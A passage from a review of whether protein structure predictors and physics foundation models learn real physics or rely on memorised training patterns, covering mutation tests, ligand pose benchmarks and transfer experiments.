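If three predictors perform the same steps in the same order, they might also store the results in compatible forms. Lu and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map, essentially a rotation, from one model's pair representation to another's, then patching the converted states into the second model. This is a stronger test than the similarity scores used to argue for convergence, because the second model has to use the converted states.

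Converted states produced hairpins in the same late blocks as a model's own states, but less often. The success rate was about 64 per cent of the normal peak when ESMFold received them, 35 per cent for OpenFold and 22.5 per cent for Boltz-1. Exchanging only the trunk's final output worked better, and 65 to 78 per cent of hairpins remained when another model's final module received that output.

One protein shows why exchanges at earlier blocks fail more often. ESMFold predicted its fold correctly, while OpenFold and Boltz-1 made the same mistake. When ESMFold's converted state was inserted into OpenFold at block 24 or earlier, the later blocks changed it back to the wrong fold, and agreement with the experimental distances stayed near 0.54. Inserting it at block 28 or later raised agreement to at least 0.98. The two models could therefore share a representation of the finished shape even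 though their trunks produced different shapes.

All three models have trunks based on AlphaFold's designs, and all three learned from the Protein Data Bank. This limits what their compatibility implies, because a shared way of storing distances could come from the common design and data as easily as from the physics of proteins.

### Charge in the evolutionary record

The steering experiments are good evidence that these networks use something like charge to choose a fold. They don't show that the networks follow the law of electrical attraction, because the compensating mutations that reveal contacts between residues also leave a pattern of paired opposite charges in the data. If a positive lysine faces a negative glutamate and a mutation makes the first residue negative, the surviving descendants will often have a positive residue at the second position. Solved structures show the same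 preference for opposite charges.

A network could learn from this that oppositely charged positions tend to be close together and like-charged positions tend to be apart. It would then respond to steering as Lu and colleagues observed, including the matching results for two positive and two negative strands. Electrical forces cause this preference, so such a network would have learned a real consequence of physics. But the law also describes how the force weakens with distance, and in a living cell the force's strength depends on the surrounding water and salt. None of the three models takes the surrounding salt content or acidity as an input.

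Other work suggests that such models rely heavily on evolutionary information. *AlphaInterp*, a 2026 analysis of AlphaFold 3, finds that the model relies mainly on the alignment of related sequences rather than on the target protein's own sequence. According to *How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* (2026), information about distances within a chain comes largely from processing the alignment, while the main trunk gradually builds up the distances between chains. ESMFold's language model could have learned the same evolutionary correlations from the many natural sequences it was trained on.

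Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the effects of steering with experiments on proteins that change shape in acid. One such protein is haemagglutinin, which is on the surface of the influenza virus. Particular histidines help control its change of shape, and histidine tends to gain a positive charge as acidity rises. Steering the charge of those histidines should then move the predicted structure towards the acid form. The test would be most informative for a protein whose acid form is missing from the training data, since AlphaFold 2 predicted the helices of RfaH even where the real protein forms a sheet.

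## Whether protein structure predictors respond correctly when chemistry changes

Researchers can also change the chemistry in a network's input instead of steering its internal states. For example, ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, has a tail of three phosphate groups with a strong negative charge. A protein that binds ATP usually holds this tail in place with positively charged residues, and swapping them for neutral ones removes the attraction. A model that had learned how charges interact should then move the ATP, or at least assign lower confidence to its position, while one that had only learned where ATP sits in such proteins would leave it where it was.

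### Emptying and blocking a binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, made changes like this to CDK2, a protein that binds ATP and helps control cell division. They picked out the 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP and replaced all of them at once, in three ways. Glycine, the smallest amino acid, stripped the pocket of its side chains. Phenylalanine, which is bulky and hydrophobic, filled the pocket. In the last version, each residue gave way to one of opposite character, according to a standard measure of how much two amino acids differ:

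d = √((Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²)

Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and each σ is a standard deviation that puts the two on the same scale. Aspartate, which is small and charged, became tryptophan, which is large and mostly non-polar (d = 4.88).

Masters and colleagues gave these sequences to four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They also ran conventional physics simulations of each pocket to estimate how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

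| Pocket | Where the models placed ATP | Share of time bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Close to its true position in all four | 0.61 |
| Stripped | In the pocket, with small shifts | 0.42 |
| Filled | In or near the pocket | 0.00 |
| Inverted | In the pocket, with little change | 0.00 |

The stripped pocket is weak evidence against the models because ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which the mutations leave intact. In the simulations, ATP still stayed bound about two thirds as often as before. The models failed more clearly on the other two pockets. Several predictions had atoms of ATP overlapping atoms of the protein, which is impossible whether or not ATP binds. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 made one sensible adjustment in the inverted pocket, where they stacked ATP's flat ring system against a new tryptophan.

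Because all four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not in any model's training data, a drug-like molecule bound to the protein MEK1. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the molecule even in the natural protein. The other three placed it correctly and then kept it in nearly the same position after every change to the pocket. But MEK1 and CDK2 are both kinases, a large family with similar ATP pockets, so the models had trained on many pockets like MEK1's.

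The largest test ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a 2016 collection, most of which were probably in its training data. More than half of the ligands (bound molecules) that it had placed correctly kept the same pose, or position and orientation, after each type of change to the binding pocket. Among predictions with confidence above 80, 78 per cent matched the true pose in the natural protein, and 42 to 52 per cent still matched it after the pocket had changed. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to the residues in a pocket, but much less often than it should.

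Masters and colleagues suggest that the error comes from the model's inputs. A few mutations barely affect a database search, so the model probably receives the same alignment and templates as before, and these still describe a protein that binds the ligand. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on alignments but Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not, and those two models also left ATP in the altered pockets. *Template Bias in AlphaFold 3 Impedes Analysis of Point Mutations* reports that a single mutation can instead change which templates AlphaFold 3 selects, so two predictions may differ for reasons unrelated to the mutation's chemistry.

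### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while keeping the protein the same. They added methyl groups one at a time to glucose, which blocks its hydrogen bonds and makes it bulkier. In the simulations, the glucose stayed bound 91 per cent of the time when unmodified, 81 per cent with one methyl group, 6 per cent with two and never with three or more.

None of the models reproduced this sharp drop. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket as soon as it had one methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but their simulations indicate that one methyl group should make little difference, so Chai-1 seems to have moved the glucose too early. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it gradually and kept it nearby. Boltz-1 was the slowest to move it and left even the fully blocked glucose close to its original site.

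The last test replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying one, two or three positive charges. The pocket is also positive, so it should repel them. One positive charge had little effect on any of the four models' predictions. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, while the other two hardly moved it. Lu and colleagues had changed a fold in Boltz-1 by steering charge, so that model contains charge information that can affect a structure, but in this test only an extreme change in the input had a visible effect.

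### Mutating whole proteins

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) spread mutations throughout 200 proteins newer than AlphaFold 3's training data. They changed 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent of each sequence, choosing substitutions to be as damaging as possible, such as a large polar residue in place of a small hydrophobic one. They favoured positions near the middle of the chain, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core. Targeting buried residues directly gave almost the same results. They compared each prediction with the model's own prediction for the natural sequence using the TM-score, where 0.5 or more usually means that two structures have the same fold.

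With 40 per cent of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins on average, and for more than 40 per cent of multi-chain complexes. It also predicted the original fold for most single-chain proteins after a tenth of the residues were deleted. The predicted contacts between chains were more sensitive to changes, and about half of them had changed substantially once a fifth of the residues were different.

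ESMFold, which uses no alignment, was much more sensitive to mutation. On the 100 single-chain proteins, its predictions changed sharply between 20 and 40 per cent mutation. For one protein with 40 per cent of its residues changed, the TM-score was 0.753 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.293 for ESMFold. Nobody has made these mutants in a laboratory, so we don't know their real structures, if they have any, or whether ESMFold was right.

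In the main test, Feldman and colleagues left the alignments unchanged when they substituted residues. When they repeated the database search for every mutant, AlphaFold 3's predictions changed slightly less than before, so the old alignments weren't the reason the predictions had changed so little. Removing the alignment had a far bigger effect. *AlphaInterp*, by two of the same researchers, applied similar mutations to 400 proteins. With an alignment, the TM-score was still about 0.70 at 40 per cent mutation, but without one the predictions were badly wrong at 10 per cent. Predictions without an alignment were poor even for the natural sequences, with an average TM-score against experiment of 0.54, down from 0.94 with one.

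Which sequences an alignment contains matters more than how many. In a subset of 61 proteins, ten relatives chosen at random brought AlphaFold 3 close to its normal accuracy. Ten near-identical relatives helped very little, because they don't show which positions can vary and which can't. Sequences borrowed from the alignments of unrelated proteins didn't help at all. AlphaFold 3 apparently needs a small but varied sample of a protein's family, and can then tolerate extensive damage to the protein's own sequence.

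### Memorised structures or familiar families?

Proteins with a common ancestor can share a fold long after most of their residues have diverged, so a predictor that keeps the same fold when most of a sequence changes is often correct. AlphaFold 3 may therefore do this without relying heavily on memorised templates, as Feldman and colleagues suggest it does. *AlphaInterp* includes 100 such proteins, in groups whose members have the same fold but are less than 25 per cent identical in sequence. AlphaFold 3's predictions for their matching regions differed by only about 3.1 ångströms, although it had probably trained on many of them. A mutant that retains 60 per cent of its residues is much closer to the original sequence than these proteins are to one another.

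Feldman and colleagues reply that evolution removes mutations that ruin a protein, whereas they chose their mutations to ruin it. They are right, and a model of the physical forces would distinguish harmless substitutions from ruinous ones. AlphaFold 3 had little chance to learn the difference, because the structures in its training data come almost entirely from stable natural proteins and include no sequences that resemble a family but fail to fold.

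These models cannot output "does not fold" or "does not bind". They have to put every atom somewhere, so they can indicate such a failure only through low confidence. AlphaFold 3's average confidence fell from 0.73 with 5 per cent of residues changed to 0.62 with 20 per cent. It dropped below 0.6, the usual threshold for a reliable prediction, at 40 per cent. With 10 per cent of residues deleted, it was 0.48. Confidence fell as it should, but probably by too little, since a protein with 20 per cent of its residues replaced so destructively would be unlikely to fold.

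Feldman and colleagues' data also count against the simplest version of memorisation. Half of their proteins had a relative with at least 30 per cent sequence similarity in the archive before the training cutoff. If AlphaFold 3 were recalling the structures of those relatives, mutants of these proteins should have kept their folds longer than mutants of the others, but there was no discernible difference. However, a protein without such a relative can still have a familiar shape. Among the single-chain proteins in this group, AlphaFold 3's confidence rose with the similarity between their true structure and the closest structure in the pre-cutoff archive (a correlation of 0.51). This could mean that it recognises common folds, or that common folds are easier to predict.

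### Removing a fold from the training data

Fold-switching proteins allow a more direct test of memorisation, because researchers can leave one of the two shapes out of the training data. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that another team had trained on fewer structures. For seven of the eight fold switchers they tested, CFold's training data included only one of the two shapes.

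Schafer and Porter generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein. CFold predicted the missing shape accurately and confidently for only one of the seven, a variant of a protein called KaiB. That prediction counts as accurate at a TM-score threshold of 0.6, but not at the 0.8 that CFold's developers used. AlphaFold 2, which was probably trained on both shapes, predicts both for nearly all of these proteins.

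AlphaFold 2 and CFold disagree about RfaH, a protein whose end can form either helices or a sheet. Given the full sequence and alignment, AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts the helices, which is correct for the protein on its own. CFold confidently predicts the sheet. The networks have the same design, but the helical form was missing from CFold's training data.

The smaller training set might have made CFold a worse model in general, but CFold still trained on more than 50,000 structures. Schafer and Porter point to earlier work in which the same design performed nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with over 100,000. That work measured ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't completely rule out that fold switching needs more data.

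AlphaFold 3 has the same weakness. Chakravarty and colleagues found that it predicted both shapes for only 7 of 92 fold switchers, most of which were probably in its training data. Missing evolutionary information doesn't fully explain such failures. Another method had found evidence of both shapes in the alignments for 56 of the proteins, yet all the AlphaFold 2 methods combined missed at least one shape for 35 of them. *Fold-switching proteins* lists ESMFold among the models with the same problem.

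Feldman and colleagues tried to provoke a switch by mutating 15 of these proteins in regions that affect switching. AlphaFold 3 mostly kept its original predictions until 40 per cent of the residues had changed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the mutations may not cause a switch in real proteins. They followed much the same destructive scheme as the substitutions in the other 200 proteins.

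*Looking inside AlphaFold's black box* (Clore, Thole and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaFold's choice between two shapes sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which adds up a score for each relevant feature and picks a shape based on the total. A related preprint, *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions*, finds that simple patterns involving few amino acids determine the choice. Adding up scores is much simpler than fully calculating the forces, but it could still approximate that calculation, since the effects of separate mutations on a protein's stability often roughly add up. The test is whether the scores match the measured effects of the mutations on energy.

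### Accuracy on unfamiliar complexes

Artificial mutations are an extreme test, and drug researchers mostly want to know how the models perform on real complexes that nobody has solved yet. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. They named the collection Runs N' Poses. For every complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data, using

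similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap between the two bound ligands

where the overlap takes account of both shape and chemical features. A prediction succeeded if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and its distances from the surrounding protein atoms were accurate.

All four models did worse as similarity to their training data fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports success rates for the least familiar group, 90 ligands with similarity below 20 out of 100: 29 per cent for AlphaFold 3, 28 per cent for ESMFold2, 21 per cent for Protenix and 16 per cent for OpenDDE. Walters notes in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go* that most co-folding studies report success rates of 80 to 90 per cent, but those rates come largely from familiar cases. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the complexes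 in PoseBusters, a popular test set, had similarity above 50.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by using a conventional docking program, which holds the protein's shape fixed and uses an approximate energy score. When they gave the program the true shape of each protein, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were no harder physically. The researchers also copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex, with minor adjustments. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate when they scored only the ligand's position.

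The models usually found the right pocket and predicted most of its structure well, even for unfamiliar complexes. They failed mainly when a ligand bound to a familiar pocket in a new way. They did better with ligands that had more than 100 close analogues in the training data, including common helper molecules that bind to many different proteins. This is a sign that the models transfer what they learn from one protein to another, but such transfer seems to require many examples.

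More training data hasn't solved the problem so far. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1. This made more of the test complexes familiar, but it didn't noticeably improve accuracy on those that remained unfamiliar. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters reports that the newer models PEARL and OpenFold3-preview also become less accurate as complexes become less similar to the training data. Boltz-1x uses simple physical rules to push atoms apart and correct distorted molecules as it builds a structure. This removes most of the impossible geometry, but accuracy still declines in the same way.

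"Memorisation" is also a misleading word for some of these errors. Walters describes work by Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca on 16 proteins that have a main binding pocket and a secondary one. The models often put ligands that belong in the secondary pocket into the main one, even though the correct structures were probably in their training data. A model that had memorised those structures would have placed the ligands correctly. More likely, most of the training examples for these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, and the models reproduced the most common placement.

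### Hundreds of new ligands for one viral protein

The best evidence for useful generalisation comes from Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, of which 489 were clear enough for a comparison. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70 per cent of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions, compared with 53 per cent for Boltz-2 and 40 per cent for the docking program DOCK3.7.

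Kim and colleagues then compared each ligand with the most similar one available before the training cutoff. They found no meaningful relationship between this similarity and AlphaFold 3's accuracy. AlphaFold 3 placed some ligands within 1 ångström of the right position even though they had little resemblance to earlier ones, so it can't have been copying whole ligands in those cases.

The apparent conflict with Runs N' Poses may come from how the two studies measured similarity. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared the pockets and the ligands' poses within them. All the Mac1 ligands bind in one pocket, many of them through the same few contacts, and up to 326 earlier ligands for the protein were public before the models' cutoffs. Many of the Mac1 complexes would therefore probably count as familiar by Škrinjar and colleagues'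 measure, even when the ligand was chemically new. Earlier data on Mac1 can't fully explain the models' accuracy, though, because Boltz-2 had the latest cutoff and the lowest accuracy of the three co-folding models.

AlphaFold 3 was much worse at predicting how the protein adapts to a ligand. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop near the pocket had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 didn't predict this movement in any of them. It found 4 of 19 cases in which the backbone had twisted and predicted 8 twists that hadn't happened. Packing between proteins in the crystal may have caused some of these movements, so the test is slightly unfair. AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the surrounding protein wrong. If it were working out the ligand's position from the forces on the ligand, errors in the nearby atoms should usually have moved the ligand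 too.

### Telling binders from non-binders

The Mac1 ligands all bind their target. Kim and colleagues also examined whether the models could recognise molecules that don't bind, using 2,340 molecules that experimenters had tested against three other proteins. The table gives the probability that a method scores a random binder above a random non-binder.

| Protein | Docking score | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength |
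|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 0.788 | 0.561 | 0.838 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 0.765 | 0.605 | 0.681 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | about 0.71 | 0.464 | about 0.71 |

The comparison favours docking because researchers had used docking to select the molecules. In addition, AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates how accurate a pose is, not how strongly the molecule binds. Even so, a value of 0.464 is slightly worse than guessing, so low confidence is a poor substitute for a "does not bind" output, which the model lacks.

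Boltz-2 predicts binding strength directly, but it may not rely much on the protein's binding pocket. In *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)*, Adury, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) stripped, filled or inverted the pockets of two proteins, much as Masters and colleagues had done. They then divided the share of binders in the top 30 per cent of Boltz-2's ranking by the share in the whole list. If Boltz-2 relied on the pocket, altering it should have cut this ratio to about 1, the level expected by chance. For the kinase JAK2, the ratio was about 3.2 with the natural pocket and between 1.5 and 2.5 with the altered ones. The ranking therefore depends partly on the pocket, but much of it seems to be based on which kinds of molecule tend to bind JAK2.

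Tests that mix familiar and unfamiliar proteins can hide whether a predictor responds correctly to changes in chemistry. In *MIRAGE* (2026), co-folding predictions of binding strength correlated with experiment at 0.588 when related proteins appeared in both the reference data and the test. Predicting the average binding strength for each protein's family, ignoring the ligand, gave 0.564. On protein families with few or no known examples, a simple model with no structural information matched or beat the co-folding models.

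### Generalisation within families

These models generalise well across the kinds of variation found in nature and in drug discovery. They can predict the fold of a new member of a protein family, or the pose of a new ligand that binds through familiar contacts, so they do more than look up stored structures. But they rely on new cases following the same patterns as old ones, and a protein with a destructive mutation no longer has its family's usual structure. The models tend to predict that structure anyway, much as a network that had learned only ellipses would predict the same orbit for a planet after its star's mass changed.

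The models' training data may contribute to these failures as much as their design does. The archive contains very few proteins that failed to fold and no record of most of the molecules that failed to bind, so a model can score well without learning what makes a structure fail. Feldman and colleagues propose training on destabilised and misfolded proteins. If a model trained this way also responded correctly to kinds of damage missing from its training data, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned physics than accuracy on another set of natural proteins.

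## Whether models trained on some physical systems carry over to others

A protein structure predictor deals with one kind of matter, so it can't show whether knowledge of one physical system helps with another. Physics foundation models allow a more direct test. Developers train them on simulations of many systems, hoping a model that has learned to predict waves, convection and exploding stars will need little extra data for a new system.

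### Predicting the next frame

Most of these simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity vary across space and time. The result resembles a film, with a grid of values for every time step. The model receives a few successive frames and predicts how the values will change:

next frame = current frame + predicted change

Training reduces the average gap between predicted and true values. Errors can accumulate in forecasts many steps ahead, as they did in the orbit networks.

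Walrus, from the research collaboration Polymathic AI, is a model of this kind. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) describes it as a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on nineteen scenarios that include plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. Most of the data come from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations.

Transfer could mean several things for such a model. The new system might follow an equation from training but with different constants, as a thicker fluid would. It might follow the same equation but behave differently, as when a smooth flow becomes turbulent, or it might follow a new equation. The data might also come from a laboratory, where instruments add noise and nobody knows the exact starting conditions. In each case, the fairest baseline is again the same network trained from scratch.

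A model's good predictions for very different systems don't show transfer if it trained on all of them. Kertai's *Training AI Models to Transfer Knowledge Across Physical Systems* gives the example of Walrus applying patterns from bacteria moving in a liquid to stellar explosions. But Walrus's training data include simulations of both swimming particles and supernovae.

### From simulations to a laboratory tank

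When a heavy fluid lies above a lighter one, fingers of each push into the other and the boundary becomes a turbulent mixed layer. Physicists call this the Rayleigh–Taylor instability. Late in the process, the thickness of the layer grows roughly as

h ≈ 2αAgt²

where A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum, g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is time and α is a growth coefficient. Most laboratory experiments give an α of 0.06 to 0.07, while idealised simulations give 0.02 to 0.03. The mixed layer in a real tank therefore ends up two or three times as thick as the simulated one. The leading explanation is the starting state. The simulations begin with fine ripples, whereas removing the barrier between two real liquids leaves much broader disturbances.

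In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Walrus without any simulations of this instability. They then fine-tuned it on three idealised simulations, used a fourth to choose the best version and tested it on a fifth. The model reproduced the simulated growth coefficient of about 0.02. It learned the main structure of the flow from just one simulation. At intermediate scales, the error in its energy spectrum (how energy is divided between large and small eddies) was 11 per cent after fine-tuning on one simulation and 4 per cent after three.

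For the laboratory test, they fine-tuned another copy on ten flat slices of a single simulation, because the laboratory cameras had recorded flat slices of the tank. This copy received no laboratory data during training. Its predictions settled at an α of about 0.02 when they gave it the first two frames of a simulation, but its late-time α rose into the laboratory range when the two frames came from a real experiment. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the starting frames. Versions that used one or three frames showed a similar rise.

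The model had apparently learned that broad disturbances make the layer grow faster, even though the simulations used to fine-tune it began with only fine ripples. It could have learned this from the later stages of those simulations, after the ripples had merged into larger structures, or from other flows in its original training.

It isn't clear how much the original training contributed. Without fine-tuning, Walrus produced unstable predictions from the laboratory frames. In the three-dimensional simulation test, three standard architectures trained on the same simulations, with the same number of training samples, soon predicted impossible flows. But those networks differ from Walrus in design as well as in pretraining, and there is no comparison with a Walrus network trained from random weights on the same few simulations.

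The agreement with the laboratory is also limited to late-time growth. The model predicted the early stages badly, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expected, because the simulations contained no moving barrier. Fine-tuning on two laboratory recordings improved the early predictions for three others.

Another test added a stable background density gradient, which pushes displaced fluid back towards its original height. In the reference simulation, the mixed layer's growth slowed and the layer stayed near the middle. Walrus predicted the same behaviour but confined the layer too weakly. Its predicted growth kept slowing for twice as many steps as the training simulations had lasted. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe this regime as absent from training. However, the original training data included Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which warm fluid rises from a heated floor and cool fluid sinks.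 Walrus had therefore already trained on flows driven by buoyancy, so the test shows transfer between related systems.

### Observations of stars and galaxies

AION-1, another Polymathic AI model, was trained on observations instead of simulations. In *AION-1*, Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) used more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. They converted images, spectra and other measurements into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained a transformer to predict them. The largest version has 3.1 billion parameters.

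Parker and colleagues froze the trained AION-1 network and fitted simple predictors to its representations. These predictors matched or approached the best specialised models on tasks such as estimating the properties of stars and classifying the shapes of galaxies. Their advantage was greatest when labelled examples were scarce, and in some cases they needed orders of magnitude less data than models trained directly on the task. Parker and colleagues also report that AION-1 can relate types of measurement that never appeared together in its training data.

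This transfer between tasks and instruments is useful, but the new tasks involve the same kinds of object as the training data. A network could learn how a galaxy's colour relates to its distance without representing the processes that make stars shine. The training data may also favour bright, isolated objects, which are easier to match between surveys, so good average results may not extend to faint or overlapping ones.

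### Pretraining compared with a fresh start

Several studies include the comparison missing from the Walrus experiment. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 254,909 simulations of air flowing past one family of airfoils, or wing cross-sections. They then fine-tuned it on two sets of simulations of a second family, which was designed to keep the airflow smooth. One set used the original turbulence model, so mainly the shapes were new. The other also modelled where smooth flow turns turbulent, which added new physics. Both sets kept the original ranges of speed and wing angle.

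Before fine-tuning, the network's lift predictions for the new airfoils were barely better than predicting zero lift. But the earlier training reduced the amount of data needed for fine-tuning. The table shows how many times more data a network trained from scratch needed to reach the same accuracy.

| New simulations used for fine-tuning | New shapes only | New shapes and new physics |
|---|---|---|
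| 1,000 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

With 1,000 simulations, pretraining helped less when the physics had changed. With more data, the benefit shrank in both cases, but it lasted longer for the harder problem. The value of pretraining therefore depends on both how much new data is available and how different the new system is.

Pochinapeddi and colleagues also froze the pretrained network and trained a small add-on, which achieved 83 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The same add-on attached to a frozen network with random weights did worse than training from scratch. The pretrained features were therefore useful for the new shapes even without further training. The team ran this test only for the change in shape.

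Tests on new equations have given mixed results. *RD-JEPA* (2026) studies reaction–diffusion equations, which describe substances that react as they spread, and reports that pretraining helped on three that were excluded from the training data. For one of them, the error after fine-tuning on a single simulation was 12.2, compared with 23.4 for the same network trained from scratch. In *MeshTok* (2026), pretraining helped two architectures on three of four new equations, but not on the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation, which comes from finance. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) found that pretraining on simple equations reduced errors on more complex systems by 10 to 25 per cent.

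*When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) found that pretraining on related equations made predictions worse once the network had two or more simulations of the new system. With 16 simulations, the pretrained network had an error of 0.186, compared with 0.094 for a network trained from scratch. The pretraining data covered only four families of equations, so more varied data might have given a different result.

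### Five architectures and 60,000 measurements

The largest controlled comparison is *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested five architectures (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon) on eight systems, including waves, chemical reactions and turbulent fluids. Each architecture had a version trained from scratch and three pretrained versions of different sizes. Three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions and five ways of measuring error over time brought the total to 60,000 measurements.

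Chu and colleagues define a regime by how complicated the starting field is and how much the system changes between frames. To vary the change between frames, they ran one set of simulations and kept every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. Combining five levels of complexity with five frame spacings gives 25 test conditions. The constants in the equations stay fixed. The complexity setting usually changes only the starting field, but in one system, Kolmogorov flow, it changes the force that stirs the fluid.

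The training data covered three of the 25 conditions: small changes between frames with simple starting fields, medium changes with moderately complex fields, and large changes with complex fields. The other 22 conditions had new combinations or values outside the training range. To measure the effect of a shift, the team divided each model's error in each condition by its average error in the three training conditions.

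Errors rose more when the frame spacing was outside the training range (median error ratio 1.9) than when only the complexity of the starting field was (1.3). The average ratios were much higher because errors on some systems were very large. For waves, errors at unfamiliar spacings were about nine times those in the training conditions.

The wave system shows why frame spacing might matter so much. A wave in this benchmark travels 0.64 grid cells between consecutive simulation frames. It moves 1.28, 1.92 or 2.56 cells per step at the spacings used in training, and 0.64 or 3.2 at the two unfamiliar ones. A conventional solver takes the time step as an input, but these models have to infer it from five input frames. A network would fail in this way if it had learned how far waves usually move in the training data instead of a rule for wave motion over any interval. The physics is the same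 at every spacing, so the failure is strong evidence that the networks' knowledge of it was tied to the training data.

Chu and colleagues compared medium-sized pretrained networks with networks of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and system (37.5 per cent). It increased the error for MPP on six of the eight systems, and for the other four architectures in 9 of 32 combinations (28 per cent).

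Pretraining increased error by 2.3 per cent on average, but one extreme result strongly affects this figure. Pretraining tripled Poseidon's error on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, although this equation was easy for most models. Without that result, pretraining would have reduced error by nearly 3 per cent on average. Pretraining also reduced Poseidon's error by 38 per cent on a decaying turbulent flow. These results are better evidence that pretraining is unreliable than that it usually does harm.

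Larger models were not reliably more accurate. The largest version was the most accurate in 23 of the 40 combinations, but the small pretrained model beat a larger one in a quarter of the comparisons between them. On waves, for example, the medium version of MORPH had a 50 per cent higher error than the small version, while the large version had a 33 per cent lower error.

Training on more complex conditions reduced the average error at unfamiliar frame spacings from 0.436 to 0.424. The error ratio still rose from 4.33 to 4.98, because errors in some familiar conditions fell even more. The higher ratio therefore means that the improvement didn't fully carry over, even though the model got better at the unfamiliar task.

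### Physical information in the representations

A model can forecast a physical system accurately even if the system's governing constants are hard to recover from the model's representations. In *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems*, Qu, Morel and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to estimate these constants from several models' representations. For shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, one constant was the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity.

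They compared two general methods with two designed for physics. The general methods are a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the representation of the next few frames, and VideoMAE, which learns to reconstruct the exact values of hidden parts of the frames. Of the physics methods, DISCO uses a few frames to infer a rule for how the system evolves, and MPP predicts the values in the next frame. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated constants.

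| Method | Swimming particles | Shear flow | Convection |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | 0.079 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| VideoMAE | 0.160 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| DISCO | 0.057 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| MPP | 0.230 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

JEPA beat VideoMAE on every system, and on shear flow it did better with a tenth of the labelled data than VideoMAE did with all of it. Predicting exact values, as VideoMAE does, may lead a network to use capacity on details that reveal little about the underlying constants. However, MPP also predicts exact values, and it beat JEPA on convection. That comparison is uneven because Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all of MPP but froze the other networks, and because MPP had no earlier training on these three systems.

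The team trained a separate JEPA model on each system, so the results don't show transfer between systems. But the results suggest that the training objective affects how easily researchers can recover physical constants, which might matter for transfer.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Walrus and obtained 22,528 features. To find features related to the physics of shear flow, they compared each feature's total activity over time with the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is swirling. The best match had a rank correlation of 0.85.

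About a tenth of the features exceeded the significance threshold, so the correlation doesn't single out a small set that represents swirling. The threshold may also be too low. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald calculated it by shuffling the enstrophy values in time, but enstrophy changes gradually during a simulation. Any feature that slowly rises or falls could correlate with it for that reason alone.

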